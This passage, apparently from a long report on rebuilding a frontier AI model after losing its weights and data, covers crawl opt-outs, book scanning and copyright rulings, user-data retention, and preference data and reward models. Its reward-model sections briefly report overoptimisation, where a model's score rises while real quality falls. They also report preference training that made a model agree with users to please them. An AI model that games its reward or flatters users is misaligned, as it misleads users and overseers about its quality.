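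A developer that lost its corpus and had to collect the text again might by then have promised not to train on some of the pages it had used freely the first time. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* (2026), Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in November 2026 to honour a single robots.txt entry that opts a site out of AI training by all of them. Anthropic has started, OpenAI plans to follow within months, Microsoft will begin in February 2027, and Google is aiming for some time that year. The entry governs how the companies use text, so their crawlers may still fetch the pages. It doesn't apply to text they have already collected, but this exemption only helps a developer that still has its copy. It is unclear whether downloading a snapshot from 2019 would count as collecting the text again. In the European Union, the AI Act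 also legally obliges providers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs.

### Platform defaults and Cloudflare

Many site owners never chose to opt out. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, writes its customers' robots.txt files, which refuse AI training by default. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to Shoptet's template, without which the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. In archived copies of 25 shops' files, the refusal appeared in 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Losing text from small shops probably matters little to a frontier model, but the case shows how quickly one company can opt thousands of sites out of AI training.

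Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites and filters out unwanted visitors, has much wider reach. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. Of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. In July, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertisements on all newly added domains. The block would also have applied to crawlers such as Googlebot, which gather pages for both search and training, so sites that blocked training would have risked disappearing from Google's search results.

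Cloudflare changed the plan before the date arrived. The revised version applied a training opt-out by default only to new domains that rely on advertising (PPC Land, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, 2026). On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced the final form, a setting called Disallow AI Training. The setting blocks pure training crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot but lets Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler keep collecting pages for search (Blaze Commerce, *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*). Existing sites that had switched on the older "Block AI bots" option moved to the new setting, and sites that had left it off now allow everything. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple honour requests not to train on the pages,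 but that Microsoft's support through robots.txt was still pending.

So the same setting blocks OpenAI and Anthropic but is only a request to Google. It also makes the survey figures above look low, because a refusal inside Cloudflare's network doesn't appear in the robots.txt file. Common Crawl's future snapshots will also lose sites. Cloudflare offers site owners a ready-made robots.txt file that disallows Common Crawl's crawler, among others, and 46 of the 47 sites that used it in Lawenda's Slovak registry sample were missing from the Common Crawl list. Cloudflare (2025) counted more than 3.8 million domains using the service to refuse training.

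*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, written about the July plan, argues that such limits hurt new AI developers most, because established ones already have the older text in their datasets. A developer that lost its own crawl would face the same limits as a new one, though it would have more money.

### Text that models have rewritten

Language models write some of the text in a modern corpus. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (Su, Kong et al., 2024) holds 4.4 trillion tokens of original text from Common Crawl and 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model generated from that text. The model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of an encyclopedia and turned high-quality pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions and lists of facts. Heavy filtering leaves too little good text for a long training run, and a model learns less from each repetition of a document, so rewording the same facts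 provides more useful training text.

If the developer loses this text but still has the model that wrote it, the source pages and the instructions, it can make more. The new text won't match the old word for word, which hardly matters for training. The time needed is

time = tokens ÷ (chips × tokens per second per chip).

Nvidia used a fairly small generator, with 12 billion weights. If one chip can produce 5,000 tokens per second with a model of that size, 1,000 chips would need a little over four days to produce 1.9 trillion tokens. A generator ten times slower would need about six weeks on the same chips, or a little over four days on 10,000.

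If the weight wipe has also destroyed the generator, the quickest solution is to use a model with public weights. It should rewrite pages nearly as well, because the facts are already there and rewriting therefore takes less skill than composing. The developer can also start pretraining on ordinary web text and save the rewritten text for the last month of a three-month run, which allows two more months to prepare it.

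The developer could even train a new generator from scratch. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 12 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That would take about two days on 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, plus some further training to make the model follow instructions. A generator of this size couldn't replace text that drew on the lost frontier model's own ability, such as long worked solutions to problems that smaller models can't solve. The developer would have to find an outside model of similar strength to write those, or wait until its new frontier model was good enough.

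## Licensed, purchased and user-generated data

Anyone can download Common Crawl, but developers also train on data that they license, buy or collect from their own users. How quickly they could replace this data depends mostly on who else has a copy. A publisher keeps the archive that it licenses out, and most books that a developer has bought and scanned are still on sale somewhere. But the developer's servers may hold the only record of users' chatbot conversations.

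| Lost data | Who else has a copy | What sets the lead time | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed archive, contract allows another delivery | The licensor | File transfer and cleaning | Days to two weeks |
| Licensed archive, contract has ended | The licensor | Negotiation | Two to six months |
| Scans of two million books, paper kept | The developer, on paper | Scanning | Two to six months |
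| Scans of two million books, paper destroyed | Booksellers and libraries | Buying, shipping and scanning | Three to nine months |
| Users' conversations and coding sessions | Sometimes the user or the user's employer | Waiting for people to generate more | Months, and some are gone for good |

These lead times are estimates, not records of actual replacements.

### Licensed archives

Under a data licence, the owner of a news archive, a list of textbooks or a database lets a developer train on it, usually for a fee. The owner keeps the originals and can easily send them again. An archive of 20 million articles at 5 kilobytes each is 100 gigabytes, which takes about 13 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. The archive takes less work to clean than web pages because its text arrives without menus and advertisements.

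The contract determines whether the owner has to send the data again. If the developer has continuing access to the archive, it can download another copy. If the developer paid for a single delivery, the owner can charge again or refuse.

A licence can also delay a rebuild when no files are missing. Suppose a developer licensed an archive for three years, trained a model on it in the first year and lost the model's weights in the fourth. Rebuilding the model would require training on the archive again, and the contract may not allow that after the licence expires, even if it lets the developer keep the files.

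A new licence takes longer because the two sides have to agree on terms. One attempt is on record because of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2024 lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. The court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) says that in February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". That spring he asked major publishers about licences for AI training but let the conversations lapse. The court thought he might have reached agreements if he had kept going, as another large technology company soon did with a major publisher. According to Publishers Weekly, the court may have been referring to deals that HarperCollins and Wiley made in 2024.

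Negotiating a new licence with a willing publisher might take two to six months, or longer if the publisher needs its authors' consent. A developer with many lapsed licences could negotiate them all at once and start pretraining without waiting for the slowest publisher.

### Buying and scanning books

Turvey's team bought print books instead. According to the District Court, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often secondhand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text, and Anthropic made its own catalogue of the collection.

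The Washington Post later found more details of the work, which Anthropic called Project Panama, in court filings. beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions* quotes the newspaper's finding that the company spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year. Literary Hub quotes a proposal that sought a firm able to scan 500,000 to two million books in six months. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that Anthropic often bought books from used-book retailers in batches of tens of thousands. The final number is redacted in the filings. The publishing analyst Jane Friedman estimates that it was possibly one million, which is lower than the court's "millions".

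The six-month figure is the best available guide to how long a replacement would take. The scanning itself takes

time = books × pages per book ÷ (scanners × pages per scanner per day).

Two million books of 300 pages come to 600 million pages. If one scanner gets through 100,000 loose pages a day, 33 scanners need six months and 100 scanners need two. A large developer has plenty of money to pay for more scanners and so shorten the work considerably. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion.

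The supply of books is harder to speed up. To keep 100 scanners busy, sellers would have to find, pack and ship about 33,000 books a day. The first round of scanning also destroyed a copy of every title, which could make rare technical books, though not bestsellers, harder to buy again.

A developer that kept the cut pages would not have to buy the books again, but keeping them would weaken its argument for fair use, meaning copying that US copyright law allows without permission. The court held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a print copy, leaving the number of copies unchanged. A developer that also stored the paper as a backup would have two copies of each book where it had bought one.

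A developer that lost the PDFs might still have the text in other copies. For training, Anthropic made a working copy of each selected book, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a tokenized copy, in which numbers stand for short pieces of text. A developer that still had the tokenized copies could train a new model on them immediately if it kept the same token dictionary.

### How long a rebuild can wait for books

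A 300-page book holds roughly 120,000 tokens, so two million books hold about 240 billion, only 4% of the 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. As with rewritten web text, the developer doesn't need the books until the last month of a three-month run. If replacing all two million takes six months, those two months of slack reduce the delay to four months.

The developer probably doesn't need all two million books. The District Court found that Anthropic included different subsets of its print-sourced books in the training data for two models, and that each subset was only a fraction of the collection. Suppose the lost model used a third of the two million. If the developer still has the list of selected titles and scans those first at a steady pace, it will have them after two months and the delay disappears. Without the list, it would have to either scan everything or repeat the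 experiments Anthropic ran with more, fewer and different books.

A developer rebuilding a model could also do without books. The court found that Anthropic came to value well-written books very highly for training, but could have trained its models without any by spending more on staff writers to produce good prose, engineers to improve bad examples, and electricity for extra training. The court didn't measure how much worse a model would be without books, and at that stage of the case it had to draw factual inferences in the authors' favour. Still, its account suggests that lacking a book collection would make a rebuild more expensive or the model a weaker writer, but wouldn't prevent the rebuild.

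### What the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy

Before it bought any books, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. At least five million came from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. The LibGen download took 11 days in June 2021, according to Slashdot. That is more than 450,000 books a day, about 40 times the fastest pace in the request to scanning firms.

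The court ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic must destroy all the original files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi. Copies made from those files must also be destroyed, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the authors.

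Some class members asked the court to order the deletion of AI models or to end training on scanned books, but the court rejected both requests as beyond the scope of the settlement.

Anthropic told the court that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The 2025 order says that Anthropic trained models on portions of both collections, so both statements can be true only if those models were never released commercially. If Anthropic's statement is right, destroying the files wouldn't delay a rebuild of any commercial Claude model.

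The settlement rules out pirating the books again, which would be the fastest way to get them back. It covers only past acts and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, so anyone whose book the company pirated again could sue.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

In mid-2022, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, two book datasets it had used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI (2025) told a federal court in New York, where authors are suing it, that former researchers at the company had built the datasets from LibGen. OpenAI had stopped using them before it deleted them, and the last model trained on them was GPT-3.5, which finished training in 2021.

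OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so it didn't need those two sets of files. But it may have had other copies of the same books or better sources by then, so the case doesn't show that a developer can do without books. OpenAI also planned the deletion and had already stopped using the data. A developer that lost its current book collection halfway through a training run would be much worse off.

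The deletion was also incomplete. In March 2024, OpenAI told the authors' lawyers that it was trying to find copies of the datasets, and it later recovered some and handed them over. Large companies copy data between many systems, so a forgotten copy may survive a loss that looks total. But a search that takes months is little help for an artifact with two months of slack.

OpenAI's reasons for deleting the files are still confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to disclose its lawyers' messages about the decision, but a district judge overturned that order in February 2026. Whatever OpenAI's reason was, legal risk gives developers a motive to delete old training data they might otherwise keep as a backup.

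### Getting the same data again under different law and prices

A developer that lawfully holds a copy of a work today may be unable to get another on the same terms later. The *Bartz* ruling on scanned books came from a single district court and doesn't bind other courts, as Silicon Canals notes. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that the application of copyright law to model training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the United States or elsewhere (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). If a higher court later ruled against scanning, a developer that had lost its library would have to license the books, while competitors might still have scans made under the old rule.

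The same uncertainty affects the price of a licence. As long as a developer may lawfully buy a used copy and scan it, a publisher can't charge much more than that costs, except for faster delivery and cleaner files. At an assumed $10 a book for purchase and scanning, two million books cost $20 million. If scanning became unlawful and publishers charged $1,000 a title, the same books would cost $2 billion. Even while scanning is lawful, there is no such limit on the price of databases and archives that nobody sells in print.

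Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* argues that the settlement strengthens publishers in negotiations over data. However, Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reports that a judge in a similar case against Meta called the market for training licences "theoretical" and held that authors aren't entitled to control it. Both can be true, because the settlement makes piracy expensive but doesn't make licences compulsory. Either way, a developer trying to rebuild quickly would bargain from a weak position, because the publisher could see that it was in a hurry.

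### Users' conversations and coding sessions

Conversations show a developer what people ask for. Coding sessions can also record the files the model read, the changes it made, the test results and the user's corrections. The customer usually has a copy of the finished code, but the failed attempts and corrections, which are much of what makes a session useful for training, may exist only in the developer's logs.

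A developer can pay people to judge answers, but it can't order real use in the same way. The time to collect a replacement is

time = records needed ÷ usable records per day.

A record is usable if the user has allowed the developer to train on it and it is good enough to keep. If the developer needs 45 million usable coding sessions and gets 500,000 a day, it has to wait 90 days.

After a weight wipe, the developer has no model for people to use, so it may not be able to start collecting user sessions for some time. Suppose the new base model is ready after three months and the developer takes another month to turn it into a basic product. Collecting the sessions then takes three months, from month four to month seven. If post-training needs them at month three, the delay is 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 months.

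If the developer instead offered its customers another organisation's model within two weeks, and the customers stayed, the delay would fall to 0.5 + 3 − 3 = 0.5 months. If two-thirds of them moved to a competitor, collecting the sessions would take nine months and the delay would grow to 6.5 months. The developer would also need permission to train on the substitute model's output, or would have to keep only what the users wrote.

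Few developers would wait that long for a complete replacement. They could start post-training with tasks written by staff or generated by a model, and add real sessions as they arrived. The new sessions would differ from the old ones because people give a stronger model harder work. Sessions with a weak substitute may contain few of the long, difficult tasks that the lost model learned from.

### Retention limits and backups

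A developer can back up its user data, but privacy law limits how much it may keep and for how long. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its stated purpose requires, and gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A developer therefore can't keep every conversation indefinitely just because it might need to retrain a model. Backups themselves are allowed, and the GDPR requires companies, where appropriate, to be able to restore personal data after a technical failure.

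A backup preserves data that users later delete. Suppose a developer saves a snapshot on the first of the month, a user deletes a conversation on the tenth, and the servers fail on the twentieth. Restoring the snapshot brings the deleted conversation back. The developer therefore has to either keep a separate list of deletions and apply it after every restoration, or destroy its snapshots on a short schedule. If it destroys them after 30 days and takes longer than that to notice a loss, it will have no good copy left.

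Some user data never reaches the developer's storage. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described a system that runs inside business customers' own clouds and checks their use of Anthropic's Fable models for misuse. In November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that business customers could now keep their prompts and the models' responses on their own servers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to relax the policy, since Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention issues among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

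Anthropic can't back up records it doesn't have. After a loss, it could ask customers for copies, but many would refuse, because they chose this arrangement to keep their data private. The records would help a rebuild only if the customers had also agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

Courts sometimes order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI told the company to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, and a district judge refused to reconsider the order in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. An archive kept as evidence would make a poor training backup because it would include conversations that users had tried to delete, and training on those would probably break the company's promises to them.

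A developer has some lawful ways to protect what it learns from users. It can remove everything that identifies a person and keep the rest, because the GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. This is difficult for coding sessions, which are full of names, passwords and confidential code. The developer can also encrypt each user's records with a separate key and store the encrypted archive offline, where an accident on the main servers can't reach it. When a user asks for deletion, the developer destroys that user's key, which makes the records unreadable without editing the archive. But the developer must protect the keys as carefully as the data, because losing all of them would make the whole archive unreadable.

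## Human preference data and reward models

Developers pay annotators to compare answers on qualities that automatic graders can't check, such as tone and when to refuse a request.

### How choices become scores

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta collects comparisons for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators read a stored conversation and rank alternative final replies. Others chat with a character and, after each turn, pick the more engaging of two replies. Annotators may also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, or rewrite bad replies. The team then discards pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, since a reward model could otherwise learn to score length instead of quality.

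A stored comparison consists of a conversation, two replies and the rater's choice between them. At 10 kilobytes each, a million comparisons take up 10 gigabytes, so a backup costs almost nothing.

To turn the choices into scores, the developer usually takes a language model and changes its last layer so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Training then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952. If *r_A* and *r_B* are the scores of answers A and B, then

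P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r_A* − *r_B*))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 82%. As in pretraining, the training program computes −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. This is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the average of this value over all comparisons.

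Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 may therefore represent quite different quality under an old reward model and its replacement. Nie and colleagues, for example, keep an answer for training only if its score passes a threshold, and they would have to reset that threshold for a new reward model.

### Losing the reward model or the comparisons

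A weight wipe also destroys the reward model, which is itself a set of weights, but the developer can train a new one quickly if the comparisons survive. Suppose it has a million comparisons, each with two replies, and each reply together with the conversation is 1,000 tokens long. Training a model of 70 billion weights, the size Meta used, on those 2 billion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about six hours on 100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for a single study, *RewardBench 2*, though most were much smaller.

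The developer also needs a language model to start from, and the choice matters. On most questions in the RewardBench 2 test, a reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would get about 25%. Malik and colleagues used reward models with a wide range of scores on this test to train the same chat model, Tulu 3 8B, by reinforcement learning. They then measured the chat model's average score on nine other tests, which had been 54.1 before this training.

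| Reward model built from | Comparisons used | RewardBench 2 score | Chat model's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu's own, some with Skywork's added | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu's own, some with Skywork's added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored best on the benchmark but improved the chat model least, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 share a base model and differ only in post-training. The experiment covers only three Llama-based reward models and one chat model, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. If the effect holds for frontier models, a developer should wait for pretraining to end and build its reward model from its own new model. That would delay the rebuild by only a few days, including checks.

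In a partial loss, a developer might lose the comparisons but keep the reward model. It could still score answers immediately. It could also replace the missing comparisons by having the reward model label pairs of answers from the new main model, but these labels would repeat the reward model's mistakes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tested a method that retrains the reward model on machine-labelled answers from the current model. The method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four settings. The comparisons are therefore more important to back up than the reward model, because a developer can rebuild a reward model from them in hours but can't recover people's choices from a reward model.

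### How comparisons age

Comparisons that survive a wipe can still lose value, because annotators made them by judging an older model's answers. If the old model never drew tables, annotators never judged one, so the reward model's score for a table is a guess. If that score is too high, reinforcement learning will train the new model to fill its answers with tables. Researchers call this overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

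When Meta tested the twelfth version of its chat model on user conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old one's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But when real users tried the new version, a measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues also tested how well reward models predicted choices in later batches of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly for stored conversations, where guessing would get 50%.

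| Newest comparisons in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Within a month, the September reward model did only slightly better than guessing on new comparisons. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch without reducing it much on older ones, so keeping old comparisons alongside new ones does little harm.

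These figures probably overstate the problem for a rebuild. Both the users' messages and the model's replies changed between batches, so the drop reflects both changes. A developer rebuilding the same model could reuse the old conversations as prompts and would mainly have to deal with the change in replies.

Ackermann and colleagues kept the questions fixed and let only the model change. They trained small language models to summarise posts, with a large reward model standing in for human annotators. Their method reuses old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write:

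weight = chance that the current model writes both answers ÷ chance that the old model writes both.

If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write the first answer and three times as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 6. In practice, the team shrank the weights heavily because a few huge ones would otherwise dominate. A one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time with reweighting, which required no new labels.

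Much of that gain came from another change, which let the model move further from its starting point. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached between 68.6% and 71.7%. Correcting for stale comparisons therefore added about one to four percentage points.

The method requires the probability that the old model gave to each stored answer. Nobody can calculate these probabilities after the weights are wiped, so a developer that wants to use the method in a rebuild has to save them beforehand. This adds only two numbers per comparison.

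Evidence is mixed on whose answers work best for direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM, a 9-billion-weight model, and found that pairs of the model's own answers worked best in 10 of 14 settings. Pairs from another model brought gains of at most 1.7 points and often none. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model's own answers don't always help, and that the diversity and quality of the answers matter too. A rebuilt model trained on the same corpus with the same recipe should also resemble the lost one much more than two unrelated models resemble each other. The old comparisons would probably be good enough for a first reward model, but the developer would need fresh ones for the last rounds of training.

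In 2023, Meta kept the preference data for its Llama 2 chat models current by collecting new comparisons every week, using answers from recent versions. For its chat characters in late 2024, it added batches about once a month and drew many of the conversations from the live product. Without a live product after a wipe, a developer would have to rely on paid annotators and stored conversations. Other teams have replaced most human comparisons with judgements by AI models.

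### AI judges, written criteria and public datasets

Olmo 3's preference stage needed no human annotators. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-weight version's data included 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 synthetic pairs from longer conversations. For another 125,000 pairs, a model with 32 billion weights wrote one answer, a model with 0.6 billion wrote the other, and the team labelled the larger model's answer as better without judging either.

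A developer could recreate pairs like these within days. At 1,000 tokens per second each, 100 chips could generate half a billion tokens of answers in less than an hour and a half. The method works because the two answers differ clearly in quality. When Ettinger and colleagues only used better models to write the answers, they saw no improvement over their older data. Scores rose once they paired each good answer with a much worse one.

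Such pairs can have unwanted effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the model agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after the preference stage as before it. It did so more often when trained only on the pairs without a judge than when trained only on the GPT-judged pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that training small models on pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, changed average scores by less than two points in either direction.

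Developers can also write down what they want and have a model judge answers against the text. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of principles. A rubric is more specific and may list what a good answer to one question must contain. A set of principles is a short document, and Anthropic publishes the one it uses for Claude, so that document would be very hard to lose. If a developer has lost its own judge model, another organisation's model can apply the principles.

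RewardBench 2 allows a comparison of these options. The table shows selected entries from the leaderboard that Malik and colleagues published.

| System | How it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion weights) | Reward model | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72 billion weights) | Language model with written criteria | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model as judge | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General model as judge | 76.5 |
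| Malik and colleagues' best (70 billion weights) | Reward model | 76.1 |

A small reward model thus beat general models that were at the frontier in 2025. Today's general models are much more capable and would probably score higher. The benchmark mostly tests whether a judge can spot objectively wrong answers, and is less informative about taste. Malik and colleagues also found that general models often gave several answers the same rating, which makes it harder to train on small differences. Reward models scored answers from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did. If outside judges share this bias, the rebuilt model could pick up another company's style.

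The best-scoring system depended on human work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In each of eight rounds, people checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labelled a larger set, guided by similar human-checked examples. The team then trained a reward model, looked for the kinds of comparison it got wrong, and collected more of those. After about a million comparisons, the process continued without people.

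Label quality mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the dataset, about 290,000 curated comparisons were enough to train a reward model with 8 billion weights that beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons brought no improvement. In tests on a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The team suspects that its AI judges were too weak, so the gap may be smaller now.

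A developer that had lost everything could download public comparisons the same day. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) lists the training portions of several open datasets, including 115,396 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 53,748 in UltraFeedback and 17,708 in HelpSteer3. The developer could also download the Skywork reward model, but Malik and colleagues recommend copying a good reward model's recipe rather than using its weights, because of the problem with reward models built from a different model. None of these sources contains a company's own decisions about how its model should behave, such as when it should refuse or how blunt it should be. For those, the developer has to write new guidelines and pay for new judgements.

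### What human data costs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that the industry spent about 3.1 times as much on labelled data in 2024 as on computing for final training runs. They added up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They divided the total by the reported computing cost of training six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

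The two sides of that ratio cover different things. The labelling companies' revenue includes work for other customers, work on models that were never released, and worked answers and practice tasks as well as comparisons. The computing side counts only the final run for each of six models, not the experiments that led to them. Both differences overstate labelling relative to computing, but the estimate also omits annotators whom developers employ directly, which understates it.

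Zhu and Kang also look at individual models, including MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples. At $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But the $100 is an assumed price for human labelling, and the ratio is proportional to it. If the average example cost less than $3.57, the computing would have cost more than the data.

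Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports, from company accounts, that computing cost more than everything else combined at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI counts $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else, excluding the cost of serving users.

Both findings can be true, because labelled data could cost more than the final run but less than computing as a whole. If final runs take between 10% and 23% of R&D computing spending, as Epoch AI found at three companies, then labelling at 3.1 times the cost of a final run would equal about 30% to 70% of that spending. The balance may also have shifted since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

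### How long new comparisons take

None of these figures show how long replacement would take. A $14 million dataset could come from 1,000 people in a month or from 50 people in two years. The time for one batch is

time = comparisons × judgements per comparison ÷ (annotators × judgements per annotator per day).

If 1,000 annotators make 50 judgements a day each, 500,000 comparisons take 10 working days with one judgement per comparison and 30 with three.

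Nie and colleagues tested whether the extra judgements are worth collecting by having three annotators judge each pair. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair with one of its three labels picked at random. On test pairs where the annotators agreed, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, up from 66.8% before this training. On test pairs with a single random label, neither improved much. A developer in a hurry can therefore collect one judgement per training pair, but it needs several per test pair to tell whether the reward model is improving.

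This may not apply to questions with right and wrong answers, because the annotators were judging how engaging a reply was. For Skywork-Reward-V2, annotators had to look up factual claims and have code tested. Liu and colleagues found that labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. With the full procedure, the gain was 3.2 points. Careful checking takes longer and often needs specialists. If 200 specialists each make eight comparisons of long answers a day, 50,000 comparisons take more than six weeks.

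The developer first has to recruit annotators, write guidelines and let people practise. That might take a week or two if a labelling company is already under contract, but four to eight weeks seems more likely if the developer is starting from nothing. The guidelines are worth backing up separately. Nie and colleagues say they could combine their batches without conflicts because their guidelines stayed nearly unchanged. If a developer lost its guidelines and rewrote them from memory, the new version might contradict the old comparisons that survived.

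Bad labels can also be worse than none. Malik and colleagues deliberately reversed choices in some of their training data, and the worst of the resulting reward models lowered the chat model's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

Most of this preparation fits into three months of pretraining. The developer can recruit annotators and have them compare answers from another organisation's model while its own is still training. But the later rounds need answers from the new model, and each round depends on the one before. Meta's batches were 25 to 41 days apart. More annotators would shorten each round, but the second still couldn't begin until the developer had trained a model on the first. These are rough estimates of the delay in a rebuild with three months of pretraining:

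| Lost | Still available | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons, guidelines, annotators | A few days |
| Reward model and comparisons | Guidelines, annotators | Two to six weeks |
| All four | Public datasets, outside AI judges | One to three months |

The middle row allows for one to three extra rounds of about two weeks each. The estimate in the last row is longer mainly because new guidelines are untested. A flaw in them may show up only after a model has trained on the resulting choices, and each correction takes another round. A developer willing to accept AI judgements for most of the data could cut these delays to a week or two, but the model might flatter its users more or follow the company's standards less closely.

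## Reinforcement-learning environments

Developers pay people to compare answers when quality is partly a matter of taste. For work with a checkable result, such as fixing a program or finding the cheapest flat, they build RL environments. Kourabi and Patel (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, 2026) attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training because they believe o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, a developer that retrained its base model but had no environments could still be several releases behind. Environments are also harder to replace than web text because developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch.

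### What one environment contains

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Two common types of environment they describe are a code repository with a failing test and a copy of a commercial website. The table breaks down an invented example of each.

| Part | Code repository | Cloned rental website |
|---|---|---|
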